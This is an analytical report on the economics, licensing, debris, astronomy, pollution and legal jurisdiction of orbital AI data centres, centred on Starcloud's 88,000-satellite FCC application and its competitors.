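Data centres in orbit would therefore cost the same as those on the ground at a launch price of a little over $100 per kilogram. Forethought says its estimate is by far the most sensitive to launch cost. But the two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume hardware that is 17% and 54% lighter, so a fall in launch prices alone would save less than the table shows.

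Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing fails each year and adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips to make up for it. That is probably too much, because 38% is the loss by the end of the fifth year, and the average loss over the five years is about 20%. Adding 25% instead would make up for the average loss and lower the orbital totals by roughly $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

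Google's Project Suncatcher paper has a narrower test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divided the cost of launching a satellite by its power and its years of life:

C = L × m ÷ (P × t)

The launch cost per kilowatt per year is the launch price per kilogram multiplied by the satellite's mass, then divided by its power in kilowatts and its life in years. For a Starlink V2 Mini satellite, with a mass of 575 kilograms, an estimated 28 kilowatts of power and a five-year life, this is about $14,700 at a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram and about $810 at $200. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity, so at $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite would cost about as much as buying electricity on the ground.

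The paper's cost comparison covers only launch, not building the satellite, and the team describes it as less than a full economic analysis. The result also depends heavily on the satellite's weight per kilowatt. A OneWeb satellite, which weighs 150 kilograms and produces about 0.8 kilowatts, would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year to launch even at $200 per kilogram.

This may help to explain a much higher estimate from inside the same company. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported in November 2026 that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data centre energy, said space data centres could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. None of the full cost models gives a ratio close to 100. But at $3,600 per kilogram, launching a OneWeb satellite costs $135,800 per kilowatt per year, which is 45 to 240 times what data centres spend on electricity. Corio's figure could therefore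 describe the energy costs of a heavy satellite launched on current rockets, but not the cost of a whole data centre.

### The cost of the satellite itself

Cheap launches won't make orbital data centres competitive if satellites stay expensive. In the model by Nishball and colleagues, launch accounts for $1.6 million of the orbital installation's $3.1 million cost, excluding servers. If launch were free, a GPU-hour in orbit would still cost about $5.40, more than twice the price on the ground.

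The other $1.5 million works out to about $49,000 per kilowatt. Deutsche Bank estimates almost the same, $50,000, for a satellite bought in 2027, and its analysts expect $13,000 by 2029. Starcloud's figure is $5,000. Forethought's totals for the $250 scenario imply about $5,000 too, which is probably one of the main reasons its break-even comes about ten years earlier than the Nishball model's.

Nishball and colleagues expect data centres in orbit to cost about 30% more than those on the ground by the early 2030s and the same around 2040. Three assumptions strongly affect this forecast. They assume that investors will at first want a return of 15% a year from orbital data centres, compared with 10.3% on the ground, and that the two rates will be equal after about ten years. They also assume that satellites launched from 2032 will last ten years instead of five because robots will repair them,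 and that launch costs will fall from $1,400–1,800 per kilogram towards $250. A delay in any of these changes would mean that costs become equal later than 2040.

SemiAnalysis also models an "Elon Musk" case, in which data centres in orbit come close to cost parity with those on the ground by the early 2030s. *Space Datacenter TCO Model*, its page advertising the full model to investors and engineers, describes this case as combining scarce capacity on the ground with aggressive assumptions about launch and chip production. The gap therefore narrows partly because data centres on the ground become more expensive.

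Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts launch and construction into a single limit:

(L + B) × m ≤ C

Turyshev estimates that a 1-megawatt satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and that a data centre on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding servers. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite would together have to cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to be cheaper than the data centre on the ground.

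The comparison is most sensitive to mass. At Starcloud-3's planned 15 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction could cost $800 to $1,000 per kilogram and still match a ground cost of $12,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt. Johnston's figures add up to $833 per kilogram, so Starcloud would narrowly meet that limit. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit falls to $300–375 per kilogram, and his launch price alone would exceed it.

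Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Turyshev calculates that, over a five-year mission, the cost of each useful year of computing rises by 27% if 10% of satellites fail each year, and by 58% if 20% fail. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on data links and operations lowers the limit by another $25 per kilogram. The test also leaves out the ground's electricity bill and the longer life of its buildings. The first omission favours the ground and the second favours orbit. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes newer papers by Turyshev on launch, replacement and nuclear power in orbit, and a final one on whether orbit can compete economically.

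### When whole satellites fail

The BCG study is more pessimistic than most. Elbert and colleagues estimate the total cost over 20 years at $660–750 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with $230–300 million on the ground. They expect an orbital data centre to cost about 1.5 times as much as one on the ground in ten years, after launch costs fall by 67% and satellite mass halves.

GPUs make up about half of BCG's orbital total, or $330–375 million per megawatt, which is more than the whole ground data centre costs, GPUs included. A GPU costs about the same wherever it is used, so BCG must have budgeted for many more of them in orbit, probably because a failure can force the operator to abandon a whole satellite with working chips on board.

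BCG's sensitivity tests support this. With the same cheaper launches and lighter satellites, a data centre in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if the satellite failure rate is 30%, and 1.5 times if it is 10%. In the most favourable case, with larger satellites, very cheap Starship flights and a 5% failure rate, orbit still costs 1.1 times as much. Starcloud has flown only one satellite, so it can't yet show what its own failure rate is.

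### The break-even estimates together

| Model | What it compares | Break-even launch price | Break-even date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | Mainly solar power on the ground and in orbit | About $500 per kg | When Starcloud-3 flies and launch is cheap enough |
| Forethought, power only | Off-grid solar and gas against a Starlink-type array | About $250 per kg | 2027–2028 |
| Forethought, whole data centre | All costs over five years | About $100 per kg | 2029–2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
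| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch against electricity bills | About $200 per kg | About 2035 |
| Turyshev | Launch and satellite against ground facilities | $250–1,000 per kg for both together | None given |
| Deutsche Bank | All costs except chips, for SpaceX | Between $398 and $170 per kg | Between 2029 and 2032 |
| Nishball and colleagues | All costs per unit of computing | No single price | About 2040, or near parity by the early 2030s |
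| Elbert and colleagues | All costs over 20 years | None; 1.1 times the ground at best | Not within ten years |

The models that include the most costs give the lowest break-even launch prices. Among models of a whole data centre, only Forethought's gives a single break-even price, which is a fifth of Johnston's.

The models also understate what Starcloud would pay for launches. Most use a current price of about $1,500 per kilogram, less than half of what a customer pays per kilogram for a full Falcon 9. For Starship, they often forecast SpaceX's own costs rather than the price it would charge. Forethought's figure of $100 per kilogram, for instance, is roughly what a flight would cost SpaceX if it used each stage ten times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%. At that margin, a launch that cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram would cost Starcloud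 $400 per kilogram.

Starcloud's main hope of doing better than these models predict is to build lighter satellites. The launch figures of Nishball and colleagues imply about 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt. If Starcloud can build a satellite at 15 kilograms per kilowatt, it can pay roughly twice as much per kilogram for launch as a competitor at 30, for the same launch cost per kilowatt.

### If power on the ground runs out

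The best argument for Starcloud is that a developer who can't get electricity at all won't care whether orbit costs 10% or 30% more. This argument has some support. Nishball and colleagues report waits of about seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia, and expect planned demand on the main US grids to exceed reliable supply from 2027. Gas turbines also have long waiting lists. Forethought cites an industry estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025.

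Delay is expensive because AI computing earns far more than its electricity costs. Nishball and colleagues put the revenue from a megawatt of AI capacity at $12–13 million a year. At the electricity price they use, its electricity costs less than $1 million a year, including cooling. They estimate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400–500 million.

Building in orbit can avoid the wait for permits and a power supply at each new site on the ground. A company with a licence for a constellation can keep launching satellites under it. Johnston told McKinsey that he expects most new computing capacity to go into space within the next decade. He told MCJ that Starcloud would serve new demand rather than replace existing data centres, and that the company would be much less useful if demand stopped growing.

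Despite high revenue, a data centre in orbit can cost too much to be profitable. In the Nishball model, a megawatt in orbit costs about $50 million a year in 2026, four times what it would earn. Even if it cost only 30% more than one on the ground, it would lose money at current rents for computing. Rents would have to rise by about a fifth for it to break even, so the shortage of power would have to be severe enough to make AI more expensive.

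Developers on the ground are already using other ways to avoid the grid. xAI's gas-powered site in Memphis opened in 122 days, according to Forethought. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply half of new AI data centre capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025, at 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. They compare predictions of a power shortage to the "peak oil" fears of the 1970s, when rising prices led companies to find new sources of oil.

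If gas turbines run short as well, a developer can still use solar panels and batteries. In Forethought's scenario, this costs only 13% more than a grid connection, which limits how much extra a developer should pay to go into orbit. With launch at $250 per kilogram, orbit costs another 13% on top of that. Orbit becomes cheaper than solar panels and batteries only when launch falls to somewhere between $100 and $250 per kilogram.

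Solar farms need about 50 to 100 square kilometres of land per gigawatt, by Forethought's estimate, and local people may object to them, but developers can build them in remote deserts. The work that suits Starcloud's satellites can tolerate a short delay, so it can run in a desert data centre just as well.

On-site power is also likely to arrive sooner and in larger amounts than power in orbit. Nishball and colleagues count 26 gigawatts of confirmed on-site capacity for data centres by the end of 2030. Starcloud's planned factory would add about 1 gigawatt a year at full speed, and Starcloud-3 may not fly until 2029 or 2030. Scarcity is a stronger argument for orbital data centres in the 2030s, if demand keeps growing and local opponents block solar farms as well as data centres.

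Nishball and colleagues expect chips to be scarcer than power for the next few years. Moving data centres to orbit wouldn't ease that shortage, and failures that nobody can repair would waste some of the chips.

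## Licences, crowded orbits and the night sky

Starcloud says one advantage of orbit is that a single licence could replace years of permits for separate sites on the ground. Its application for that licence, which would cover 88,000 satellites (file SAT-LOA-20260202-00073), still appeared to be pending at the FCC in early December 2026. SpaceX had applied five days before Starcloud and already had approval for up to a million satellites.

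### What the FCC decides

The FCC assigns radio frequencies to commercial satellite operators so that their signals don't interfere. It also sets launch deadlines, which stop companies from reserving frequencies they never use, and rules on collision risk and disposal. By law, it must also decide whether a licence would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

No US agency specifically licenses computing in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses the rockets, and the FCC licenses the radios. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on keeping space usable, commented on Starcloud's application in *SWF Filing* (2026). It pointed to an executive order that could fill the gap. The order directs the Commerce Department to develop a way to authorise space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, which may include orbital data centres.

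In approving SpaceX's constellation, the FCC found that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. It had taken a similarly narrow view of its role in July with Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to light the ground at night with mirrors in space. Physics World's *Astronomers express outrage after regulators approve space mirror permit* reports that the FCC approved only the radio operations of one demonstration satellite.

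Astronomers object that no licensing agency other than the FCC can consider their interests. The FCC has used its licences to protect astronomy before. According to the American Astronomical Society (AAS), it directed some operators to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, and they signed agreements as a result.

### Starcloud's application

The FCC accepted Starcloud's application for filing on 13 March, which only opens it to public comment, although Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) reported that the FCC had accepted "the scheme".

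Starcloud wants to fly its satellites in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 kilometres up, in shells no more than 50 kilometres thick. The satellites would cross the equator at about 6 a.m. local time on one side of Earth and 6 p.m. on the other. Starcloud told the FCC that they would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time. That is slightly optimistic, since even at 850 kilometres they would spend about 2% of the year in Earth's shadow. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, calculate that only dawn-dusk orbits above about 1,400 kilometres avoid eclipses completely.

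The satellites would send most of their data by laser through other companies' networks. isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation* lists Starlink and the planned networks of Amazon and Blue Origin. Starcloud asked for radio frequencies in the Ka band "strictly as a backup", with 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals from the ground. Satellite broadband companies also use this band.

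Because it would use so little radio, Starcloud asked the FCC to waive several rules. When several companies want the same frequencies, the FCC normally considers their applications together and divides the spectrum. Starcloud asked to skip this step. It also asked to be exempt from a bond of up to $5 million and from the deadlines for launching half of a constellation within six years and the rest within nine.

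The AAS strongly opposed waiving the bond, arguing that the bond discourages companies from holding orbits they don't use or abandoning dead satellites. But $5 million spread over 88,000 satellites is only $57 each, compared with about $2.5 million to build and launch one Starcloud-3, so the bond would discourage hoarding only a little. It would do almost nothing about debris, because an operator loses it for missing launch deadlines, not for leaving dead satellites in orbit.

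Most of the formal comments came in April. NASA wrote that it was "difficult" to tell whether Starcloud's plans would work at full scale, and that the company hadn't supplied enough information to calculate the collision risk. The satellite operator Viasat warned of radio interference and safety risks. Both comments appear in *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), which DarkSky International and two other campaign groups sent to the FCC. The environmental law group Earthjustice published the petition. Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to deny or postpone every waiver until Starcloud provided more technical detail.

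Feilden gave the FCC some of that detail in a letter on 17 September. Boley and colleagues cite the letter for a satellite area of 1,320 square metres, close to the 1,300 square metres implied by the original application. SpaceX and Cowboy Space sent the FCC similar letters within a day of Starcloud's, so the agency may have asked all three companies the same questions.

The FCC took 294 days to approve SpaceX's application after accepting it for filing. At the same pace, it would decide on Starcloud's around the start of January 2027, but it has no fixed deadline.

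### The SpaceX approval as a precedent

SpaceX had asked for most of the same waivers as Starcloud, including exemption from the launch deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC still set deadlines, but made them longer than usual to match the timetable for large constellations used by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies internationally. The table uses the same deadlines for Starcloud.

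| Stage | SpaceX's deadline | The same terms for Starcloud |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | November 2033 | 7 years after approval |
| 10% of the constellation | 100,000 by November 2035 | 8,800 after 9 years |
| 50% | 500,000 by November 2038 | 44,000 after 12 years |
| All | 1 million by November 2040 | 88,000 after 14 years |

Starcloud could meet the first two deadlines even if Starship were several years late. At its planned rate of 100 satellites a week, it could build 8,800 in 20 months. The third would be much harder, because that rate would sustain only 26,000 satellites, and Starcloud would need to build about 170 a week to sustain 44,000. If it missed a deadline, the FCC would probably limit the licence to the number of satellites already in orbit, as it normally does.

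CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* describes the other conditions. SpaceX may use the two Ka-band ranges only to track and control its satellites, and only as a backup or in an emergency. It must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, and it can't claim protection from interference from others. Starcloud requested the same two ranges, so the FCC could easily offer it the same terms. SpaceX's licence lasts 15 years from when the company certifies that its first satellite works.

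SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without bringing them back into the atmosphere.

The approval makes it more likely that Starcloud will get a licence. Its constellation is less than a tenth the size of SpaceX's, it wants the same frequencies, and the FCC has already ruled that the astronomical and environmental objections lie outside its jurisdiction. The remaining risk is mostly debris, because the FCC does regulate that and NASA found Starcloud's information inadequate. SpaceX has more evidence to offer than Starcloud, which has operated one satellite and plans to fly entirely at or above 600 kilometres. SpaceX has operated thousands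 of satellites, gave the FCC a detailed collision analysis for its first shells, which are below 600 kilometres, and promised more data later.

### Collisions in the dawn-dusk orbits

About 15,000 active satellites were in low Earth orbit when Secure World Foundation filed its comments in April. The foundation mainly objects that current safety rules apply to each satellite separately, so every satellite in a huge constellation could pass while the constellation remained dangerous. The table applies the per-satellite figures in the foundation's filing to Starcloud's plan.

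| Risk for each satellite | For 88,000 satellites | For each year's 17,600 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fail to leave orbit as planned | 880 dead satellites | 176 |
| 1 in 1,000 has a collision | 88 collisions | About 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 causes a casualty on the ground | About 9 casualties | About 2 |

These are the results if every satellite only just meets the standard, and a careful operator should do much better. Even so, 18 collisions a year would be disastrous. The only known accidental collision between two intact satellites, in 2009, left about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

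Dawn-dusk orbits will be especially crowded because almost every company that wants to compute in space prefers them. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites between 500 and 1,800 kilometres, and Cowboy Space for 20,000 between 700 and 1,000. SpaceX's plan is much denser. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) models it with about 245,000 dawn-dusk satellites between 707 and 744 kilometres, in the middle of the range Starcloud wants. Each ring in the model has 11,131 satellites, spaced about 4 kilometres, or half a second's flight, apart.

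Satellites in the same ring move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they approach each other slowly. But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit can travel in either direction, going north over the evening side of Earth or over the morning side. Two satellites going opposite ways at the same altitude would meet almost head-on near the equator, at about 15 kilometres a second. Operators can prevent this by giving each direction its own altitudes, as Boley and colleagues think Blue Origin intends to do. Several companies sharing the same region would all have to agree on who flies where.

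Starcloud argues, correctly, that its satellites would fill only a tiny fraction of the available space. If it spread 88,000 satellites evenly over 250 rings, each a kilometre above the last, neighbours in a ring would be about 127 kilometres apart. The AAS compares Starcloud's argument to saying racing drivers needn't worry about crashes because their cars cover so little of the track. The collision risk comes from satellites that leave their assigned places, through a failure or while climbing to their orbits, and from debris that nobody controls.

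About 1% of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit, according to data cited by Boley and colleagues. They also cite the CRASH Clock, an estimate of how soon a potential collision would arise if all operators stopped steering their satellites. It was less than three days at a time when no company had yet launched a large orbital data centre constellation.

Starcloud says its satellites will be controllable throughout their lives and easy for others to track. Releasing them at a lower altitude first would deal with early failures, but not with satellites that fail after the climb. A rough calculation using the area-to-mass ratio in Starcloud's filing suggests that a dead satellite would fall from 600 kilometres in about a year or less, but would take more than a decade from 850 kilometres, depending on the Sun's activity. The FCC requires operators to dispose of satellites within five years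 of the end of their mission. Starcloud could greatly reduce the risk of dead satellites staying in orbit for years by operating near the bottom of its altitude range, but its satellites would then have longer eclipses.

Secure World Foundation wants the FCC to approve constellations in stages, with each expansion depending on how safely the operator has flown so far. Starcloud has offered phased deployment and further study. DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, objects that the company would do this only after the FCC had approved the whole constellation. Starcloud would then have less reason to stop if the early results were bad. The FCC approved all one million of SpaceX's satellites at once, so Starcloud will probably ask for the same.

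### The night sky

The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that Starcloud's satellites would be lit "throughout the entire night" for many observatories and leave streaks in images. Starcloud answers that people would see them only near dawn and dusk.

Starcloud is closer to the truth for most of the world. The satellites would nearly always be in sunlight, but at midnight most observers would be too far away to see them. A satellite at 600 kilometres is above the horizon only for people within about 24 degrees of the point beneath it, and at 850 kilometres, within about 28 degrees. Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so at the equator the ring of satellites would set less than two hours after passing overhead at about 6 p.m. Full darkness begins there about 70 minutes after sunset, so the satellites would be low in a dark sky for roughly half an hour. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright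 satellite constellations*, likewise expects SpaceX's dawn-dusk satellites to be above the horizon only in twilight.

Starcloud's answer is wrong for places far from the equator in winter. Boley and colleagues found that people above 60 degrees latitude could see part of such a ring throughout the winter night. At 30 degrees, roughly the latitude of Chile's large observatories, the rings would still be high as the winter sky approached full darkness. Twilight is also valuable to astronomers because it is the only time they can search for asteroids that stay close to the Sun in the sky.

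How much harm the satellites did would depend on their brightness. Boley and colleagues treated each one as a dull sphere that scatters sunlight in all directions. This simple model had matched the average brightness of early Starlinks. The formula is:

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2ζ ÷ 3π²) × ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

V is the satellite's magnitude, a brightness scale on which lower numbers are brighter and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. −26.77 is the Sun's magnitude. ζ is the satellite's area in square metres multiplied by the share of light it reflects, which the team assumed was 20%. φ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, and R is the distance to the satellite in metres. The last term is dimming by the air, which is 0.15 magnitudes for a satellite directly overhead.

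A Starcloud satellite of 1,320 square metres, 700 kilometres overhead at dusk, would have a magnitude of about −0.5, brighter than nearly every star. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites at that height be fainter than about magnitude 7.3, which is too faint for the naked eye. Starcloud's would be about 1,300 times brighter than that limit. It could be much fainter in practice, because a flat panel that faces the Sun at dusk is nearly edge-on to someone directly below it. Jangid and colleagues modelled a 400-kilowatt satellite with a more realistic shape and found a typical magnitude of about 6, at the limit of what people can see, with flashes from the solar panels reaching 2 to 4.

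Boley and colleagues modelled three other constellations, assuming each satellite has an area of 800 square metres. The table shows how many satellites would be brighter than magnitude 5 and at least 10 degrees above the horizon on a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude. The Starcloud figures are scaled up from the results for the two smaller constellations.

| | Satellites in orbit | Visible at once |
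|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.2 million (the sum of the orbits in its filing) | 79,000 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 6,000 |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 1,500 |
| Starcloud (scaled) | 88,000 | About 6,600–10,200 |
| Stars, for comparison | – | 470 |

Starcloud's lower orbits would somewhat reduce the number of its satellites visible at night, while their larger size would increase it. But unless Starcloud makes its satellites much dimmer than the model assumes, they would outnumber the visible stars by more than ten to one for part of the evening.

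The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is especially vulnerable to satellite streaks because each of its images covers a very wide area. Jangid and colleagues simulated a year of its observations with nearly a million data centre satellites overhead. On the worst nights, 80% of the images contained at least one streak from a sunlit satellite, and the average over the year was about 20%. Near twilight, the streaks typically ruined 5–10% of the pixels. A constellation a tenth as large, about the size Starcloud wants, still left streaks throughout the year. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits made up half of the simulated constellation but caused more than half of the damage.

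The total number of satellites across all constellations also matters. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (2026) cites a European Southern Observatory study that put the limit for ground-based astronomy at roughly 100,000 satellites, provided all are fainter than magnitude 7. Starcloud's planned 88,000 and the 15,000 already in orbit would slightly exceed that limit, even if SpaceX added no more.

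Starcloud has promised "established brightness mitigation measures" without saying which. SpaceX has tried several on Starlink, and its satellites are still brighter than astronomers recommend. Starcloud also can't easily move to a less visible orbit. It told the FCC that its system is "not economically viable at scale" without the steady sunlight of its planned orbit. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) calculates that a structure the size of the company's original 4-kilometre array would look almost as large as the Moon and be visible in a blue sky.

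The AAS also worries about heat and radio noise. It told the FCC that thousands of hot radiators could blind sensitive infrared telescopes. Air already glows at the wavelengths where radiators are brightest, so for telescopes on the ground, a faint general glow would matter less than individual satellites crossing an image. Nobody appears to have modelled this for Starcloud. Starcloud's use of lasers would reduce deliberate radio transmissions, but computers and power converters also leak radio noise. Satellites emit both heat and radio noise even in Earth's shadow.

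### Pollution from launches and re-entry

All of Starcloud's satellites would eventually burn up in the atmosphere. With the full constellation in orbit, one would burn up about every 30 minutes, or up to 52,800 tonnes of material a year. Meteoroids bring in perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, although estimates vary widely. Even the 26,000 satellites that the planned factory could sustain would add 15,600 tonnes a year, about as much as meteoroids do.

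Satellites also contain different materials from meteoroids, particularly more aluminium, which forms fine particles of aluminium oxide as it burns. The AAS cites research suggesting that these particles could change how the atmosphere absorbs heat and help clouds to form. Boley and colleagues describe the metal pollution from a million satellites as orders of magnitude beyond anything yet modelled. Starcloud's share would be much smaller, but nobody yet knows what amount would be safe.

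Starcloud says its satellites would burn up completely, and that any surviving piece would hit the ground with less than 15 joules of energy. That is about the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres, and US safety standards don't count such pieces as a danger to people. If Starcloud is right, the casualty figures in the earlier table would fall close to zero. But the more completely a satellite burns, the more metal it leaves in the atmosphere, which is the other objection.

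Launches add exhaust gases and soot to the atmosphere. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), a paper from Saarland University in Germany, estimated that computing in space could cause up to ten times the carbon emissions of the same work on the ground, mainly because of launch and re-entry. The result depends heavily on how much power a satellite produces for its weight. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, which produces about 2,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Shared among 33 Starcloud-3s, that comes to around 10 grams for each kilowatt-hour they would use over five years, compared with about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour from a gas power station.

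That calculation leaves out methane leaks, satellite manufacturing and the effects of soot high in the atmosphere. Still, if Starcloud-3 meets its weight target, carbon dioxide from the rocket is a weak argument against it. Metals, soot and damage to the ozone layer are better reasons for concern because scientists know much less about them at this scale.

DarkSky International and the other petitioners asked the FCC in July to study all the proposed constellations together before licensing any. They rely on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. The FCC's rules, last overhauled in 1986, assume that most licences need no such study. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC hadn't explained why that assumption was still appropriate for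 large constellations.

The FCC has proposed excluding space operations from the Act because they take place outside US territory. The petitioners reply that the exclusion covers only activities whose effects are entirely outside US jurisdiction, and that light and falling metal from the satellites would reach the United States. This is a good argument on the wording of the law. They add that if the satellites were outside US jurisdiction, the FCC couldn't license them. That is less convincing, because a country can regulate its own companies' activities abroad.

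The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation without an environmental review, and Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reports the critics' reaction. A court could still order a review, but the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies on much of how they carry out these reviews, which makes a successful challenge harder.

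### Who has authority over a computer in orbit

No country can claim orbit as its territory, but under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a satellite, including its computers and data, stays under the law of the state that registers it. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. Newsweek quotes Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, who says this makes the United States internationally responsible for SpaceX's satellites. It would be responsible for Starcloud's in the same way.

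A company couldn't easily escape regulation by registering its satellites in a country with looser rules. Under a UN convention, only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a country that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. The United States is always a launching state for a satellite that flies on Starship from Texas. An American company also remains under American law wherever its computers are, and US courts can order it to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

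Little published legal work seems to deal directly with AI regulation in orbit, but the main laws don't appear to contain a loophole. Wherever the chips are, the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and in many cases to those whose systems produce results that people use there. A government that wanted to stop an AI service running on a Starcloud satellite could act against the company, its customers or the ground stations.

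Putting data centres in orbit avoids some rules. No town council can refuse planning permission for a satellite, and no state can limit its water use or noise. The people affected can comment to the FCC instead. Well over a thousand did so on SpaceX's application, but the agency has said many of their concerns are outside its remit.

Inspection would also be harder. Some proposals for regulating advanced AI would put government evaluators inside companies or let inspectors check which chips a data centre contains. Inspectors could examine a satellite in the factory, but after launch they would have to rely on its data and the operator's records. But a large orbital data centre is very hard to hide. Other countries can track every launch, photograph the satellites, and estimate from the size of a solar array how much computing it can power.

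## Competitors and Starcloud's dependence on SpaceX

SpaceX launched Starcloud's first satellite and will launch the next two. Starcloud needs SpaceX's Starship for its larger satellites and SpaceX's Starlink network to carry their data. SpaceX is also building a competing fleet.

Most of Starcloud's competitors have filed plans for more hardware than they have flown. The five American companies in the table that have applied to the FCC want to launch about 1.26 million satellites in total, but all the programmes together have flown only 13.

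| Programme | AI satellites flown | Filed or announced | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | 1 | 88,000 satellites | Starcloud-2 in 2027 |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | None | Up to 1 million, approved | First satellite in late 2027 |
| Project Suncatcher (Google) | None | Clusters of satellites, such as one of 81 | Test in 2027, larger launch in early 2029 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | None | 51,600 | Not known |
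| Cowboy Space | None known | 20,000 | First launch of its own rocket in late 2028 |
| Orbital | None | 100,000 | GPU test in 2027 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | 12 | 2,800 | Not known |

### The smaller and slower rivals

The Chinese programme has flown the most satellites, with 12 in orbit. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government, and the satellite company ADA Space launched them in May 2025, about six months before Starcloud-1. Forethought reports that the satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also have laser links, which Starcloud has yet to fly. But the developers put the satellites' combined speed at 5 quadrillion operations a second, only about two and a half times the peak of one H100 if they mean 8-bit operations. The programme is unlikely to take Starcloud's early customers, who include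 US government agencies.

Google is moving slowly on Project Suncatcher, which Beals (2026) calls a "long-term moonshot" in *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*. After the 2027 test, Google plans to launch several satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029. Each would have about as much computing capacity as one data-centre rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). Johnston expects Starcloud-3 to fly in 2029 or 2030, so Google could have similar satellites in orbit first.

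Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, applied for its constellation in March 2026. It has its own large rocket and a very rich owner, but has said much less about its satellites than SpaceX has about its own.

Cowboy Space has apparently raised $275 million and is developing a rocket as well as satellites. Aetherflux began with the idea of beaming solar power to Earth, which Starcloud's founders rejected. In December 2025 it announced a computing satellite for early 2027.

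Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, was five months old when Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) reported on its application. It wants 10 gigawatts of computing, or 100 kilowatts per satellite. It had raised $5 million, or $50 for each satellite in its application, compared with about $5,100 for Starcloud. An FCC application is therefore very weak evidence that a company can build what it describes. Popa's *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (2026) reports that Orbital's first test will put a GPU on another company's satellite, on a Falcon 9 rideshare in 2027.

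Starcloud is well ahead of the other American startups. Quartz (2026) ranked it "the farthest along" because it had operated hardware in orbit. It also has the most money. El Español's *Startups con más de 800 millones invertidos compiten con Musk y Bezos* (2026) reports that more than 800 million has been invested in the startups, and Starcloud's $450 million is about half of that whether the figure is in dollars or euros.

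### SpaceX's Starmind

Starmind's first satellite design, AI1, is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open, according to SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*. Its computers would draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. SpaceX gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a mass of about 2.1 tonnes if the company means peak power.

Starcloud-3's planned figure is 67 kilowatts per tonne, almost the same as SpaceX's. The spacecraft's low mass is Starcloud's main hope of doing better than the independent cost models predict, but it would give the company no advantage over SpaceX.

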